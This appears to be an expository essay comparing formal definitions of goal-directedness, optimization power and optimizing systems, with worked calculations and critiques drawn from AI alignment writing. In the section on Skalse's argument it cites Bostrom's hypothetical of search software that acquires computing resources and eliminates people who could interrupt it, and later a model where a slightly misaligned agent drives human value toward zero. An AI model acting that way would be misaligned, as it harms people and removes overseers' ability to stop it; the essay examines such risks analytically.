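# Five formal definitions of goal-directedness and what their disagreement shows

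## How goal-directed system, agent and optimizer differ

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving so as to bring about some outcome. Most people would say that a person walking to the shop for milk has this property and a stone falling off a cliff does not, even though the stone reaches the ground more reliably than the shopper gets the milk. The difference is hard to define. Researchers in artificial intelligence have produced at least five formal definitions, which do not cover the same systems: a measure of optimization power in bits, an account of "optimizing systems" that return to a target, a Bayesian test for distinguishing agents from devices, a procedure for discovering agents in causal models, and a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

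### Why researchers want a definition

Most of this work comes out of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. In a familiar argument from the field, a version of which appears in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an AI system that pursues goals very competently will probably be better than people at attaining them, so people face a serious risk wherever its goals differ from theirs. Because the argument applies only to systems with goals, some prominent researchers have called for systems that are deliberately not agents, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Anyone who builds such a system needs a way to check that it is not an agent.

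Ordinary usage does not settle what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's describes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word in AI back to 1973 and quotes textbook writers of the 1990s complaining that nobody agreed on its meaning. Bent proposes that an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, keep some running record of that environment's state, and behave in a goal-directed way. This definition therefore depends on what "goal-directed" means. Bent explains it as multi-step pursuit of objectives that adapt to the environment, which is a fair description but leaves readers to judge whether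 a thermostat qualifies.

A formal definition of goal-directedness might serve three purposes. It could sort systems, classifying the shopper as goal-directed and the stone as not. It could also grade them, so that a developer could tell whether a system became more goal-directed during training. The most demanding purpose is predicting what a system will do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical program that learned to find the door in mazes where every door happened to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the program might go to either, and its training record is consistent with both. Predicting which it will choose requires knowing what its goal is, not just that it has one. A definition can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, which matters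 when two definitions disagree.

### Optimizing systems, optimizers and agents

Alignment writing often uses "goal-directed system", "agent" and "optimizer" interchangeably. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), separates three tiers of system. A neural network that picks out faces in photographs is only an AI system. It turns input numbers into output numbers, and if someone overwrites a number partway through, nothing in the network corrects it. A tree belongs to the next tier up, which Flint calls optimizing systems. An optimizing system moves from a broad set of states to a small one and keeps doing so when disturbed. The tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and if someone cuts it off at the base, it sprouts a new trunk and grows again.

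Goal-directed agents make up the top tier. An example is a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a certain spot. The robot and ball together also form an optimizing system, but one can distinguish the part that acts (the robot) from the part it acts on (the ball), and a tiny change to the robot's memory would send the ball somewhere else. A tree has no separate part that acts in this way, and changing its target would require rewriting the DNA in all its cells at once.

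An optimizer is narrower than an optimizing system. It is a part of the world that pushes another part towards states that rank higher in an ordering. In its wiki entry *Optimizer*, Dovetail, a group that has tried to settle the terminology, suggests a test for identifying that part. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, that region is credited with the optimization. The test is too broad, because a person whose liver is removed stops making money, but hardly anyone would call the liver an optimizer of bank balances. Flint takes the liver case, which the researcher Daniel Filan raised, as a reason to drop the word "optimizer" and talk only about whole systems. Dovetail keeps the word but concedes that the test may not be sufficient.

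An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected consequences. Alex Altair, commenting on the post *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, argues that uncertainty separates agents from other systems. Optimization only requires a state to move up an ordering. Suppose the ordering runs from A, the worst, to E, the best, and a system at C can choose between two gambles. The first has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering doesn't determine which gamble is better. That requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. If the utilities from A to E are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. Raising E to 5 makes the second gamble better, by 3.0 to 2.4, and lowering E to 3.5 makes the first better, by 2.4 to 2.1, though neither change alters the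 order of the five states.

Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 7 turns the scores of 2.4 and 3.0 into 31 and 37, so the agent chooses as before. The ratios of differences between utilities also stay the same. With E at 5, the step from D to E is worth twice the step from C to D, both before and after the rescaling. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves these ratios too. This constrains any formal definition that uses utilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls a measure "very questionable" if rescaling the utilities changes it.

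Altair gives natural selection and gradient descent as examples of optimization without agency. Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, computes the direction in which the error falls and takes a step that way, without comparing gambles. Another commenter challenged this distinction by imagining a ball rolling down a hill with three holes in it. If the ball ends up in the large hole twice as often as in the medium one and ten times as often as in the small one, those frequencies look somewhat like weights on outcomes, yet nobody considers the ball an agent. Altair works only with deterministic systems, where such frequencies never arise, but is not totally confident that gradient descent can't be redescribed as calculating an expected utility.

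Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" in yet another sense. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition does not depend on the system's effects on its surroundings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Plants are not optimizers either, because they only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Flint, by contrast, counts a tree as an optimizing system. Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they expect it to produce coherent objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

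### An argument that trades on the word

Joar Skalse, a co-author of that paper, showed what can go wrong in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). The target is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about "Tool AI", software that is supposed only to find solutions to problems. If its search methods become sophisticated enough, Bostrom writes, the software may start to plan the search itself, and the plan might begin with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Spelled out, the reasoning Skalse objects to looks something like this:

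1. The software is a powerful optimizer.
2. A powerful optimizer pushes the world towards its target.
3. So the software will push the world towards its target.

Premise 1 is true if "optimizer" means anything that runs a search, and premise 2 is true if it means something that steers its surroundings. No single meaning makes both premises obviously true.

Skalse gives examples to show that a system can search for solutions without steering its environment, and vice versa. A linear program solver searches for the best quantities under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet that covers a list of nutrients. But if its output were connected to a simulated world, there would be no reason to expect that world to move in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and stores what it has learned in a table, comes to steer its environment systematically,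 though by Skalse's account it runs no internal search.

Several readers disagreed. One argued that a program looking for the quickest way to finish its own calculation might find a method that involves acquiring extra hardware. Another argued that training can turn a system that only searches into one that steers. Both could well be right about some systems, but each adds a premise, about how the system works or how people trained it, that the original argument lacked. Skalse asks readers to compare two computers. One solves linear programs very fast, while the other solves them and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. These differ in kind, and the harmless one may be the better solver. Abram Demski draws much the same distinction in *Selection vs Control*, using "selection" for searching and "control" for steering. Demski notes that Hubinger and colleagues restricted themselves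 to selection, and that it isn't obvious they should have.

### Policies, causal graphs, bits and stances

The term "policy" also recurs in the definitions. A policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side or the other. Its policy might be to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side the cheese is on.

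A causal graph is a drawing of what directly affects what. The mouse's graph has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's movement, and from both of those to the result. The graph and its probabilities let us work out what would happen if somebody interfered. If somebody forced the mouse to go left, the arrow into its movement would no longer matter, but the other arrows would still hold. MacDermott and colleagues think it is natural to define goal-directedness with causal models, because pursuing a goal means having a certain effect on the environment.

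Bits measure how improbable an event is. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit, one with probability 1/4 carries two, and one with probability 1/1024 carries ten. In general, the number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can calculate from its physics, or rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as rational, ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. A spectator who could not guess any of a champion chess program's moves can still use this stance to predict, correctly, that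 the program will win. For Dennett, people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". He mentioned Dennett's stance and Flint's essay among the existing attempts, and described his own definition as very mechanistic. Two hypothetical chess programs that always make the same moves show how far apart these are. One searches through continuations, while the other looks up each position in an impossibly large table. Anyone predicting their moves from outside has equal reason to ascribe the goal of winning to both, but only the first is an optimizer on Hubinger's definition.

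### Every behaviour maximizes something

Coherence arguments are one reason to define a goal-directed system as one that maximizes a utility function. These arguments show that if an agent departs from expected utility theory, some other strategy does better than the agent's in at least one situation and never does worse. Many people concluded that a very capable AI system would look like a maximizer of expected utility and would therefore be dangerous in the ways that goal-directed systems are.

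Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, blocks the second step with a construction that takes one line. Take any policy whatever. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* an action, and set

*U(h, a)* = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Over a hundred steps, the policy scores 100, while a policy that departs from it even once scores at most 99. The first policy therefore maximizes *U*, and the same construction works for any policy. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about bricks and bottle caps, since a bottle cap perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

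The function *U* is useless because nobody can write it down without already knowing everything the system will do. Allowing only utilities over states of the world, and not over the system's own actions, still leaves trivial utility functions. A rock on a beach, for example, is an excellent maximizer of the rock's being where it is, and that function is short and simple. Hubinger and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an objective inside the system that a search uses. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the construction as technically sound and turns to whether modelling the system as a maximizer is worth the trouble, which for the rock it plainly isn't. AI Impacts also accepts the construction, but maintains that coherence still exerts some force towards goal-directed behaviour. Any definition of goal-directedness needs a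 way to exclude trivial functions, and much of the disagreement among the five comes from their using different ways of doing so.

Five systems are useful for bringing the disagreement into the open:

- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.
- A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever someone lets it go.
- A rock has tumbled into a pipe and happens to block it, though nobody put it there.
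- A tree grows towards its full size and regrows after damage.
- A frozen go-playing network is a neural network that learned to play the board game Go and whose weights no longer change.

The definitions give conflicting results for these systems, and there are three possible explanations. Goal-directedness may be one concept that researchers have not finished defining, in which case further work should make the definitions converge. There may be several legitimate concepts that share a name, each suited to its own purpose. Or the concept may be inherently vague, so that no definition will fit all the cases people want it to cover.

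## Optimization power measured in bits

The earliest of the five definitions expresses goal-directedness as a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the fact that people can often predict where an intelligent being will steer events without predicting its moves. Someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't guess the next turn but knows the trip will end at the airport. Optimization power measures how small the destination is compared with all the places the car could have ended up.

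The calculation needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, which can be simple counting. Take the outcome that occurred, count it together with every other outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the total. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

*OP(x)* = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as *x* / number of all outcomes)

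Suppose there are eight outcomes and the second best occurs. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 and the worst 0.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses a default distribution *p*, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is being optimized:

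*OP(x)* = −log₂ (sum of *p(y)* over all outcomes *y* at least as good as *x*)

If the best of the eight outcomes has a default probability of 1/64 and the second best 3/64, reaching the second best scores 4 bits, because the default probability of doing at least that well is 4/64, or 1/16. Reaching the best scores 6 bits. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its outcomes, so one that is equally likely to lead to either of these two scores 5 bits.

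Yudkowsky relates these bits to the ones in physics. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so the world has improved by one bit according to the ordering, even though its total entropy hasn't fallen.

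### Choosing the ordering afterwards

The formula accepts any ordering of outcomes, which raises the same problem as the utility function of the rock on the beach. If we toss a coin 30 times and then rank the resulting sequence above all the others, the formula gives the coin 30 bits of optimization power.

Yudkowsky deals with this outside the formula. Ascribing preferences to something makes sense only if stating them, along with how powerful the thing is, shortens the total description of what happens afterwards. Describing an ordering with one arbitrary sequence at the top takes about as long as describing the sequence itself, so it saves nothing. There must also be no better description without preferences. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough, and adding that the coin wants to land heads doesn't help. The description test, rather than the number of bits, therefore separates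 the shopper from the stone, and its result depends on what the person applying it can predict.

Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work, because the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were none. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that this only restates how people infer anything from evidence, and doesn't help to track the pace of AI development, for example. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a more specific flaw. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though the default probability of doing that well is only 1/1024. To weigh the evidence, we also need to know how probable the result would be if there were an optimizer, which optimization power doesn't measure.

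### Effort and the two buttons

Optimization power depends on which outcome occurs, not on how it came about. Another commenter compared a landscape with one hill to one with many. Reaching the highest point scores the same in both if a random choice is equally likely to land on it, even though finding the highest of many peaks seems to take a more powerful optimizer than climbing the only hill. Yudkowsky replied that effort is a different quantity, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search can be trivial for another. A program can now play perfect checkers, so by the commenter's reasoning, playing checkers would take no optimization.

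A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sharpened the objection by imagining two buttons. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. If we count over all possible worlds, pressing the first button scores vastly higher than pressing the second, although both are equally easy to press.

A sensible default distribution removes part of the difficulty. If someone pressing at random would hit each button half the time, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. But the two outcomes still get different scores for the same effort. The same reader pointed out that choosing the default distribution already requires knowing what is easy and what is hard, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The essay *Meaning & Agency*, quoted in a comment on Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Optimisation Measures* (2023),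 finds a similar problem in the airport example. To work out where the car would have gone without a capable driver, we have to forget the driver's abilities while keeping everything else we know, so we must already have identified the driver as an agent. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking agents we have already located than for locating them.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair argued in reply to a different critic that the number of bits measures optimization but doesn't define it. It measures how far a system has moved up an ordering, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. This is a good answer to the complaint that the formula doesn't explain what optimization is, but it doesn't help much with the buttons objection, which is about whether the formula measures the right amount.

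### When the size of the improvement matters

The formula also uses only the order of the outcomes. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

Measuring optimization power in bits gives odd results for gambles, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show with an example. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3. A safe action guarantees the middle outcome, while a gamble gives the worst or the best with equal probability. The safe action has a higher expected utility than the gamble, 3 against 2, but it scores only 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 0.79, the average of 0 and 1.58.

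*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues more generally that an ordering of outcomes can't rank gambles on its own. Averaging the bits does rank them, but only by treating the bits as a numerical value for each outcome. Looking for the agent with the highest average then means maximizing an expected reward, which the ordering was supposed to make unnecessary.

One natural repair is to ask what share of the default expected utility, and not of the default probability, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Since utilities have no natural zero, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts them from the worst outcome, *w*:

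*OP(x)* = −log₂ (*A* / *B*)

Here *B* is the sum of *p(y)* × (*u(y)* − *u(w)*) over all outcomes, and *A* is the same sum over only the outcomes at least as good as *x*. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but outcomes that can't happen do, which is a problem. In the example, reaching the best outcome scores 0.81 bits, because it supplies 4/7 of the expected utility. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises the score to 1.58 bits.

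The worse the imaginary outcome is, the less the differences among the real ones matter, until the formula gives the same answers as Yudkowsky's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that this makes the score arbitrarily low, but their formula doesn't do that. Their objection still holds, because a measure shouldn't depend on a possibility that nobody will ever face. The repair also fails in the kind of case that motivated it. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best of three outcomes always scores 0 bits, however close it is to the best.

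John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utilities to bits through codes. Morse code uses one symbol for the common letter E and four for the rarer Q. In general, the most efficient code for outcomes with probabilities *q(x)* spends −log₂ *q(x)* bits on outcome *x*. Wentworth converts a utility function into probabilities, so that better outcomes get shorter codes. In base 2 the conversion is

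*q(x)* = 2^*u(x)* / (sum of 2^*u(y)* over all outcomes *y*)

Each world-state *x* has a code whose length in bits is a constant minus its utility, *u(x)*, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected code length. For someone who wants a house, states with a finished house get short codes and states with piles of lumber get long ones, so building the house shortens the code that describes the world.

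Because the match is exact, the bits are just units of utility. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, going from the worst outcome to the best saves 4 bits. Multiplying the utilities by 10 changes nobody's preferences, but the same move then saves 40 bits. Wentworth points out in the post that every utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each positive scaling. This doesn't undermine Wentworth's project of finding a basis for agency in information theory, but it means the method can't serve as a scale.

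The discussion under Wentworth's post returned to the question of effort. A reader imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable and every arrangement is equally likely by default, either person's success scores about 44 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, though filling the top row takes much more work. Wentworth replied that the work matters because people could have used the energy for something else, so a full calculation would have to include the rest of the world.

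### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out formally what they wanted. A measure would give a score to each combination of a default distribution *p*, the distribution *pₐ* that results from an action *a*, and a utility function *u*. They listed six formal conditions:

1. Continuity: the score never jumps when *p*, *pₐ* or *u* changes slightly.
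2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all the utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action scores 0 if its expected utility equals that of the default.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with higher expected utility has the higher score.
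6. Convex-linearity: choosing between two actions at random, with given probabilities, scores the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

The sixth condition holds exactly when an action's score is the average of the scores for its individual outcomes. Similarly, in information theory, the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages. A seventh, informal condition is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if, for instance, it depends on impossible outcomes. It is interesting if it might lead to insights that are hard to get from utilities directly.

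MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that a measure satisfies the six formal conditions if and only if it has the form

*OP(p, pₐ, u)* = the expectation of *v* under *pₐ*

where *v* is the original utility function, shifted so that its expectation under *p* is zero, and rescaled by a positive factor that varies continuously with *p* and *u*. By condition 6, the score is an average over outcomes of some function. Condition 5 means that this function ranks all gambles in the same order as *u*. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the function is *u* itself, up to a shift and a positive rescaling, and condition 4 fixes the shift. (Strictly, the result has to leave out utility functions that rate all outcomes equally. Shrinking any utility function towards zero turns it into one of these without changing its score, so continuity would force every score to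 be 0.)

One such measure divides the gain in expected utility over the default by the gap between the best and worst utilities. In the three-outcome example, the default expected utility is 7/3, so the safe action scores (3 − 7/3)/4, or 1/6, and the gamble scores (2 − 7/3)/4, or −1/12. This correctly ranks the safe action above the gamble, but the scores are only expected utilities, shifted and rescaled. They also behave oddly, because adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 would shrink both almost to zero.

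MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result "moderately strong evidence" that any measure satisfying the six formal conditions must fail the seventh. This is weaker than an impossibility theorem, which would show that the conditions contradict each other. The seventh condition is too vague to contradict the others, and the result leaves the choice of scale open. For example, one could divide by the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution, which impossible outcomes don't affect. The safe action would then score about 0.39. It is hard to decide whether that is interesting without knowing what the measure is for, and they suggest in the post that the search may need clear uses to guide it.

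One reader doubted conditions 4 and 5. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions give the robbery a lower score, even though it may be much harder to pull off. The reply was that we might want to credit only useful optimization, but that the reader's intuition was also reasonable. As with the buttons, the dispute is over whether to measure how good a result is or how hard it was to get.

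### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present in the same post, gives up convex-linearity. It starts from how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of what anybody wants. The proposal measures disturbance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

*D(p‖q)* = sum over all outcomes *x* of *p(x)* × log₂ (*p(x)* / *q(x)*)

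The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D(p‖q)* is the average number of extra bits it takes to describe outcomes that follow *p* with a code designed for *q*. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Garrabrant's score for an action that raises expected utility is the smallest *D(p‖p′)* over all distributions *p′* with expected utility at least as high as the action's.

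The safe action in the example makes the middle outcome certain, which is an infinite disturbance by this formula because it rules out two outcomes that the default allows. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the three outcomes would have given the same expected utility of 3, with a divergence from the default of 0.14 bits. The safe action therefore scores 0.14, because the rest of the disturbance was not needed to reach that expected utility. An action that only moves probability between equally good outcomes scores 0, however large the disturbance.

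An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the default. The gamble scores −0.02, so this measure ranks the two actions correctly.

Garrabrant's measure satisfies the first five conditions without reducing to expected utility, but dropping the sixth has a drawback that appears even with two outcomes, one good and one bad, that are equally likely by default. An action that raises the chance of the good outcome to 90% scores 0.74 bits. Tossing a coin to decide whether to take that action or do nothing gives a 70% chance, which scores only 0.13 bits, much less than half of 0.74. The score applies to a whole distribution and can't be divided among the outcomes. Guaranteeing the single best outcome also scores infinity, whether there are two possible outcomes or a million. If all outcomes were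 equally likely, Yudkowsky's measure would give 1 bit for two outcomes and about 20 for a million, which seems closer to what people mean by hitting a small target.

The table compares these measures with one that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel adapt from a suggestion in Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Their version divides the change in expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility at the start. An increase from 10 to 20 scores 1. If we add 90 to every utility, the same increase is from 100 to 110 and scores 0.1.

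| Measure | Continuity | Scaling | Translation | Zero if unchanged | Monotonicity | Convex-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Utility counted from the worst outcome | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Altair, adapted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Garrabrant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Yudkowsky's measure fails the zero condition. With eight equally likely outcomes, chance alone scores an average of 1.09 bits, because the score can be positive but never negative.

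### Optimizing power as an input

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similar quantity instead of measuring it. The paper models an agent that shifts a default probability distribution over states of the world towards the states it values. A number *k*, the agent's "optimizing power", sets the strength of the shift. At *k* = 0 the distribution doesn't change. Raising *k* never lowers the expected value by the agent's standards, and as *k* grows without limit the probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. One rule with these properties multiplies each state's default probability by *e* to the power of *k* times the state's value, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

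The paper uses this model to study what happens when an agent's values differ slightly from people's. In its railway example, two trains approach a junction that can end up in four states. People value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If the four states are equally likely by default, their expected value to people is 0.5. Under the rule just described, this value falls to about 0.26 at *k* = 10 and approaches zero as *k* increases further. Yudkowsky's measure, applied to the agent's ordering, cannot exceed 2 bits here, because the crash has a default probability of 1/4.

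*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a comparable parameter for "optimization pressure", which limits how far an agent's choice among policies can move from a uniformly random one. In both models the researcher sets the number in advance, whereas Yudkowsky's is calculated afterward from how likely the result was to happen without optimization.

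## Systems that return to a target after being disturbed

Optimization power depends only on the outcome that occurs, so a ball gets the same score whether it rolled to the bottom of a valley or somebody dropped it there. Flint's definition of an optimizing system, in *The ground of optimization*, also depends on where else the system could have started and what happens if something disturbs it on the way.

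The definition uses three sets of states. The configuration space contains every state the system could be in. The basin of attraction contains the states from which the system ends up in the target set, which is a small part of the basin. An optimizing system tends to move into the target set from anywhere in the basin, even when something disturbs it.

Flint insists on looking at whole systems, including whatever moves them toward the target. For a house under construction, the system might be a sealed chamber containing the materials, the blueprint, the builders and their food. If someone removes a wall, the builders put up a new one. But if all the atoms in the chamber were scrambled, no builders would be left to finish the house. Every basin has a limit like this, and Flint describes a system pushed past it as dying.

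### Overwriting the square root of two

Flint's first example is a program that computes √2 by minimizing (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² is 2. It starts with an estimate of *x* = 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the slope of the function at the current estimate, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2).
2. Stop if the slope is within 0.00000001 of zero.
3. Otherwise, subtract 0.001 times the slope from the estimate.

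At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The slope there is about −3.98, which gives an estimate of about 1.008. Close to √2, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, and the program stops after roughly 1,300 steps.

Suppose someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 5 while the program is running. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and the estimates keep falling until they reach √2. The change affects only the number of steps, whereas overwriting a variable in use would make most programs crash or give a wrong answer.

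Flint writes that the initial estimate can be "any number whatsoever", which is too strong. An initial estimate of −3 leads to −√2, which minimizes the function equally well. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops and returns 0. At 30 the slope is so steep that the next two estimates are about −78 and 1,802, and the estimates keep growing in magnitude until the computer can't store them. The program still fits the definition, but its target set contains both roots, and its basin extends only to about 22.4 in either direction and excludes 0.

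### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. The program withstands changes to its estimate but not to its code. A ball rolling into a valley withstands a push, but it won't reach the bottom if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier across the slope.

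A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint concludes that the system with the robot is more robust, and that optimization is a matter of degree. But the robot also adds new ways to fail. Changing a single bit in its code might disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Which system is more robust overall therefore depends on how much weight each kind of disturbance is given.

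Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that acts from the part it acts on, which is easy for the robot and the ball but not for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Reversing a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up. The tree, with its DNA copied in every cell, is in between.

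A review posted under *The ground of optimization* objects that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target by definition. The objection seems right, even for disturbances that change the rules by which a system moves and not only its state. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) separates these cases, using "robustness" for withstanding changes in a system's parameters and "resilience" for rejecting noise. But Flint's systems include the valley as well as the ball, so tilting the valley is just another change of state. The main task is then to say which disturbances a basin should be wide enough to absorb.

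### Billiard balls and satellites

Flint gives two examples of systems that don't optimize. Billiard balls bouncing around a table eventually stop, but if someone moves one while they are in motion, they stop in a different arrangement. A satellite that gets a small push moves into a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one.

The verdict on the billiard balls depends on the choice of target. They don't return to any particular arrangement, but friction always brings them to rest. The states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny part of all the combinations of position and velocity, and nudging a ball doesn't stop the system from reaching them. Flint counts a change of velocity as a disturbance for the ball in the valley, so it is hard to see why velocities shouldn't count here. (How far the choice of configuration space is up to the observer is a question for later.)

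Flint's essay is inconsistent about satellites. Towards the end, Flint says that a target set is what mathematicians call an attractor, and gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle. A limit cycle is a repeating loop that the system returns to after a small disturbance. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists it as one of three kinds of attractor, along with stable equilibria and chaotic attractors. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle because its mechanism restores the usual swing after someone nudges the pendulum. A satellite doesn't return to its original orbit after a nudge, as Flint says earlier in the essay, so the earlier verdict is correct.

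### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint also tests the definition on two counterexamples that Daniel Filan had raised against earlier definitions. Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* discusses definitions that say a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. Filan includes Yudkowsky's definition in this group. A bottle cap counts as an optimizer under these definitions because it keeps far more water in the bottle than there would be without it. The example came largely from Abram Demski.

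Filan admits that the cap isn't a very compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky can reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "optimizer". The example of the liver and the bank balance is harder to dismiss this way, because a liver is so complicated. It is also hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would raise the balance much.

Flint answers that the bottle cap's target set is no smaller than its basin. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint rejects the question about the liver, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. In Flint's view, the optimizing system is the person and the economy together. We can still consider a smaller system, made up of the liver and the body that supplies it. A liver grows back after a surgeon removes part of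 it, so this is an optimizing system whose target is a full-sized liver rather than money. That result seems reasonable.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the same kind of definition also leaves out real optimizers. He draws on thought experiments in which a person does something deliberately but would have ended up doing it anyway. Suppose a second robot stands by to move the ball if the first one fails. Removing the first robot would not change where the ball ends up, even though the first robot is the one moving it. This is not a problem for Flint's definition, because Flint would count the ball and both robots as one system.

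Filan wanted a definition based on internal workings, so that someone could tell whether a program optimizes by inspecting its code, without running it. In a later review of the bottle cap post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. Flint's definition is not of this kind, because it concerns what a system does when disturbed.

### How small the target must be

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but doesn't say how small. The universe as a whole tends towards maximum disorder, but Flint says it isn't an optimizing system, or is an extremely weak one, because almost all its possible states are close to maximum disorder.

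The comparison also depends on how we describe the system. A program that sets an 8-bit variable to zero narrows 256 possible values to one. With a 64-bit variable, it narrows about 18 quintillion to one. If all values are equally likely by default, Yudkowsky's measure gives 8 bits in the first case and 64 in the second, though the program does the same thing in both.
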